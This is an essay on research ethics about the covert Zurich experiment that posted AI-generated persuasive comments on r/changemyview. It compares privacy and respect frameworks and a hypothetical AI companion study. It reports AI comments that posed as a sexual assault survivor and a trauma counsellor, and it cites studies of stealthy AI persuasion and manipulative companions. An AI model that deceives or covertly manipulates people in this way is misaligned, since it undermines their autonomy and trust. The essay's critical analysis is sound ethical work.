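The objection to profiling does not cover the experiment's generic condition, in which nobody inferred anything about the members. A member published an opinion, asked for replies, and got a reply to what she had written. A critic could still object that her text went to the researchers and presumably to an AI company, but people who post on a public forum invite readers, and this objection alone would hardly explain most of the outrage. The generic comments were about as persuasive as the personalised ones, so an ethics board that objected only to the profiles would have allowed covert persuasion that was about as effective.

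**Deception.** A member who reads "I am a sexual assault survivor" will probably give the writer's view of sexual assault more weight. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. A reader can inspect an argument about teachers' pay without knowing who wrote it, but she has to trust that a stranger has the memories he describes. Jaidka and Ahmed labelled 64.7% of the comments as drawing authority from personal experience, which a language model doesn't have.

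Contextual integrity is hard to apply to this lie because one of the theory's five parameters, the subject, is missing. The sentence about the assault has a sender, a recipient and an information type, but the survivor was made up, so no one's personal information was shared. A defender of the theory could answer that norms can also require disclosure, since the forum's ban on AI comments entitled members to know what was writing to them, and the researchers withheld it. This answer is good but incomplete, because it treats the invented survivor as a missing disclosure, and being deceived about a rape is a larger grievance than not being told about a piece of software.

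**Influence without consent.** Members do ask for arguments, as the researchers said, but they ask other members who have agreed to the forum's rules. Asking doesn't make them volunteers for an experiment. Their consent depended on those rules, and the researchers relied on it after breaking them. We don't know whether the comments changed anyone's mind for long, because awarding a delta takes little effort. A small effect would mean less harm, but members still would not have consented to the experiment.

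**Damage to the forum.** Sarah Gilbert, who had earlier surveyed Facebook users about research, asked after the disclosure, "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" A real survivor who posts on r/changemyview may now meet suspicion, even if she joined after the experiment ended. The researchers had promised from the start to disclose the study, so they should have counted the effects of disclosure among its risks, even if secrecy would have preserved trust. No individual's consent would have covered this harm, because it falls on everyone who uses the forum.

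### Extending the theory to all of a context's norms

Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, offers the most direct repair to Nissenbaum's theory. He keeps its structure but applies it to every norm of a context, including best practices, standards of evidence and professional virtues, so that a departure from any of them is a prima facie violation. His main examples are AI tools in mental health care and in the measurement of poverty. A psychiatrist, for instance, is supposed to rule out other conditions before settling on a diagnosis. A program that matches symptoms to labels skips that step and so fails the standards of psychiatry, even if it leaks no data.

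Mussgnug also criticizes the broader habit of treating AI as a new moral domain for which ethicists must devise new principles. He thinks this excuses developers from learning the rules that already apply to them. He quotes the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn, who joked that if using a computer makes something a matter of computer ethics, then robbing someone with a scalpel is a matter of medical ethics.

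The Zurich case supports him. Posing as a trauma counsellor to win an argument was wrong by the forum's existing norms, without any new principle of AI ethics. The forum had a written rule against AI comments and an unwritten rule that people tell the truth when they describe their own lives. His approach also explains why the same conduct could be harmless elsewhere. On a forum for collaborative fiction, an invented survivor would break no norm of honesty, because everyone there writes about invented characters.

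The approach can identify a violation only where a norm already exists. In 2021 few forums had a rule about AI-generated comments, and a team that posted them without any false autobiography would have broken no established norm that is easy to name. It also matters who can waive a norm. If the moderators, who have authority over the forum, had secretly agreed to the experiment, each member would still have been just as mistaken about who was replying. Mussgnug can answer that research is also a context with its own norms of consent, and he cites the Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report among the norms that mental health care has inherited. The two contexts then have to be reconciled, and he offers no more of a method for that than Nissenbaum does. The charge of conservatism also applies to his approach, and he gives much the same reply as she does.

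### Asking how the system treats people

In *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) start from the conversation instead of the context. Because people apply social expectations to interactive machines even when they know the machines have no intentions, Alberts and colleagues propose judging a conversational system as a social actor, by whether it treats a person with respect. Drawing on psychological research, they take respect to mean affirming the person's need to feel autonomous, competent and socially valued.

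They sort the harms into three groups. A system can hurt someone directly, by insulting her or congratulating her on walking zero steps. It can influence her behaviour harmfully, by misleading or manipulating her. It can also harm her gradually over a long relationship, through conduct that would be trivial if it happened only once.

The false survivor belongs in the second group. A member who changes her mind because of a fabricated memory has not made up her own mind in the way she believes, so posting the comment fails to respect her autonomy. On this account, the wrong is what happened to her, so the objection would apply even on a forum with no rules.

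This case is difficult for Alberts and colleagues' approach because they give great weight to how a user *feels* treated. The researchers reported that members never raised the suspicion during the experiment that AI had written the comments. Someone who received a courteous reply, thanked its author and awarded a delta may have felt thoroughly respected. She had grounds for complaint only once she learned the truth. In this case, respect has to include facts she didn't know at the time, such as who was writing and why. The duty also has to belong to the researchers, since a program can't owe anybody anything. And because the approach is limited to one person and one system, it is of little help in assessing the effects on the thousands of members who only read the exchange, or on the forum itself.

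### The rules on deception and debriefing

Psychologists have argued about deceiving participants for decades, and ethics boards have working rules for it. Besides the American conditions for waiving consent already described, *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists debriefing, which means giving people relevant information afterwards whenever appropriate. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst gives a similar list and adds the consent of the community's own authorities, a rule first meant for research in villages.

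| Hurst's condition | The Zurich experiment |
|---|---|
| The risk is no greater than in daily life | Doubtful, since in her view the false trauma therapist probably ruled this out |
| No other method can answer the question | Doubtful for most of the questions |
| The knowledge is worth the lack of consent | Disputed between the university and its critics |
| People learn of the study as soon as possible and can withdraw their data | The members heard from the moderators, 40 days after the researchers had written to them |
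| The community's authorities agree | Nobody asked them |

The researchers' defence is strongest on the second condition. They argued that earlier experiments used paid participants who knew they were being observed. That is a real limitation, and no laboratory can reproduce a forum where people bring opinions they actually hold.

Other teams have nevertheless concealed a good deal from people who had agreed to take part. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants gave informed consent and learned at the end whether a human or an AI system had been persuading them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), researchers gave an AI agent a hidden incentive, then revealed it in a full debriefing. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a study in which researchers set out to mislead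 people. The consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate, and everyone in the misleading conditions had to complete a corrective debriefing before leaving.

Such experiments can measure behavior as well as opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots for two months. One chatbot quietly argued against the participant's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about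 21 percentage points.

Kalla's finding supports the Zurich researchers' reason for going to Reddit, since it suggests that people do behave differently outside short, artificial tasks. But it also suggests that researchers can learn this with a purpose-built chatbot, without using one in a community that has forbidden them.

If the study had to take place on r/changemyview, the team could have approached the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask first. Members willing to take part could have added a tag to their posts, knowing that some replies over the next three months would come from an AI system but not which ones. The AI accounts would have claimed no personal experience, and the tag would have warned other readers. Volunteers would have been more suspicious than ordinary members, and perhaps more interested in AI, so the results would have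 reflected natural discussion less closely. The moderators might also have refused. That would have been inconvenient, but it would not have made the study impracticable in the sense that justifies a waiver of consent, because otherwise people's opposition to an experiment would become a reason to run it without asking them.

Debriefing has its own limits online because a team may be unable to find everyone it deceived, which is a reason not to deceive them. The researchers excluded 583 of the experiment's 1,061 posts from the analysis because the posts had been deleted. The people who wrote those posts were exposed to the experiment without contributing to its results, and some may be impossible to reach. Other people read the comments without replying, so no list of participants would include them. Sen and colleagues compare this kind of research to medical trials that deliberately infect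 healthy volunteers, where researchers must also stop the infection from spreading to anyone else.

These rules come closest to settling the Zurich case. The ethics committee applied some of them a year before the disclosure, when it recommended informing participants and obeying Reddit's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university now plans a stricter review that includes coordinating with online communities before an experiment begins.

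### Dependence on a companion

A study can also harm people without deceiving anyone. Suppose a university gives forty lonely adults an AI companion for twelve weeks. The companion runs on the university's computers, the participants know what it is, and the team deletes the logs on the agreed date. By the tenth week, one participant talks with it for two hours every evening and has stopped going to her choir. When the team switches it off at the end of the study, she is worse off than when she enrolled, even though every information flow was appropriate.

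On Mussgnug's approach, the team would ask whose role the companion had taken. If it acted as a therapist, the norms of therapy help, because therapists prepare clients for the end of treatment, and a competent one would ask about the choir. If it acted as a friend, the norms of friendship offer much less guidance, because friendships don't normally end on a date set by a protocol. Companion products fall between these roles, so the analyst may again be able to choose the one with more lenient norms.

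Alberts and colleagues are more useful here than in the Reddit case because they look at how a relationship develops over time. One of their examples of manipulation is a system that asks a user, "Why are you ignoring me?" A companion that said this on the participant's choir nights would plainly be at fault. A companion that is patient, attentive and always available is harder to judge. Each message makes her feel valued, which is one of the needs that respect is supposed to affirm, but together the messages may make other people seem like hard work. Reading the transcripts for disrespect would not reveal this, so a team using this approach has to ask whether her life outside the conversation is growing or shrinking.

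The rules on deception are the least useful here. The researchers hid nothing, so a debriefing could only tell her that the companion was a program, which she has known since the first day. Ordinary safety monitoring helps more. Medical researchers who infect volunteers use the lowest dose that will work and monitor people during and after the study. A companion trial could similarly set a daily time limit and include a short weekly call about sleep, outings and time with other people. The team should decide in advance what will prompt a longer conversation, such as someone wanting to cut down but being unable to for two weeks in a row.

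Reliance isn't harmful in itself (people rely on hearing aids, for example), so the team should use the calls to check for losses and distress more than hours of use. The team can shorten the sessions over the last three weeks and put the participant in touch with a local group before her access to the companion ends. Moving her to a commercial companion would spare her the loss, but a company would then profit from her attachment.

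### Whether a privacy theory should cover these wrongs

Nissenbaum could reasonably reply that none of this counts against her theory. A theory of privacy doesn't have to account for deception or loneliness, just as a theory of fair wages doesn't have to account for assault. The objection applies only to people who use contextual integrity as a complete ethics review.

Stretching the word "privacy" to cover deception would also make it less useful. If inventing a rape survivor counted as a privacy violation, so would almost any breach of a social rule, and the word would no longer help a board distinguish two problems that need different remedies. On r/changemyview, deleting the profiles would have dealt with much of the privacy problem but none of the deception, while banning false identities would have dealt with much of the deception but left the privacy problem in place. This is less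 of a problem for Mussgnug because he reads contextual integrity as a way to explain and assess objections to new practices, not as a definition of privacy. But Nissenbaum's 2019 statement defines privacy as appropriate flow, so anyone who accepts that definition should find another name for the wider set of norms.

The reply is weaker on how boards work in practice. A committee that has carefully filled in a table of information flows may feel that it has examined the ethics of a study, and the generic condition would have looked almost blameless in such a table. The simplest safeguard is to add separate questions to the review form: what will people falsely believe, what is the system meant to get them to do, who besides the participants could be affected, and what happens to them when the study stops?
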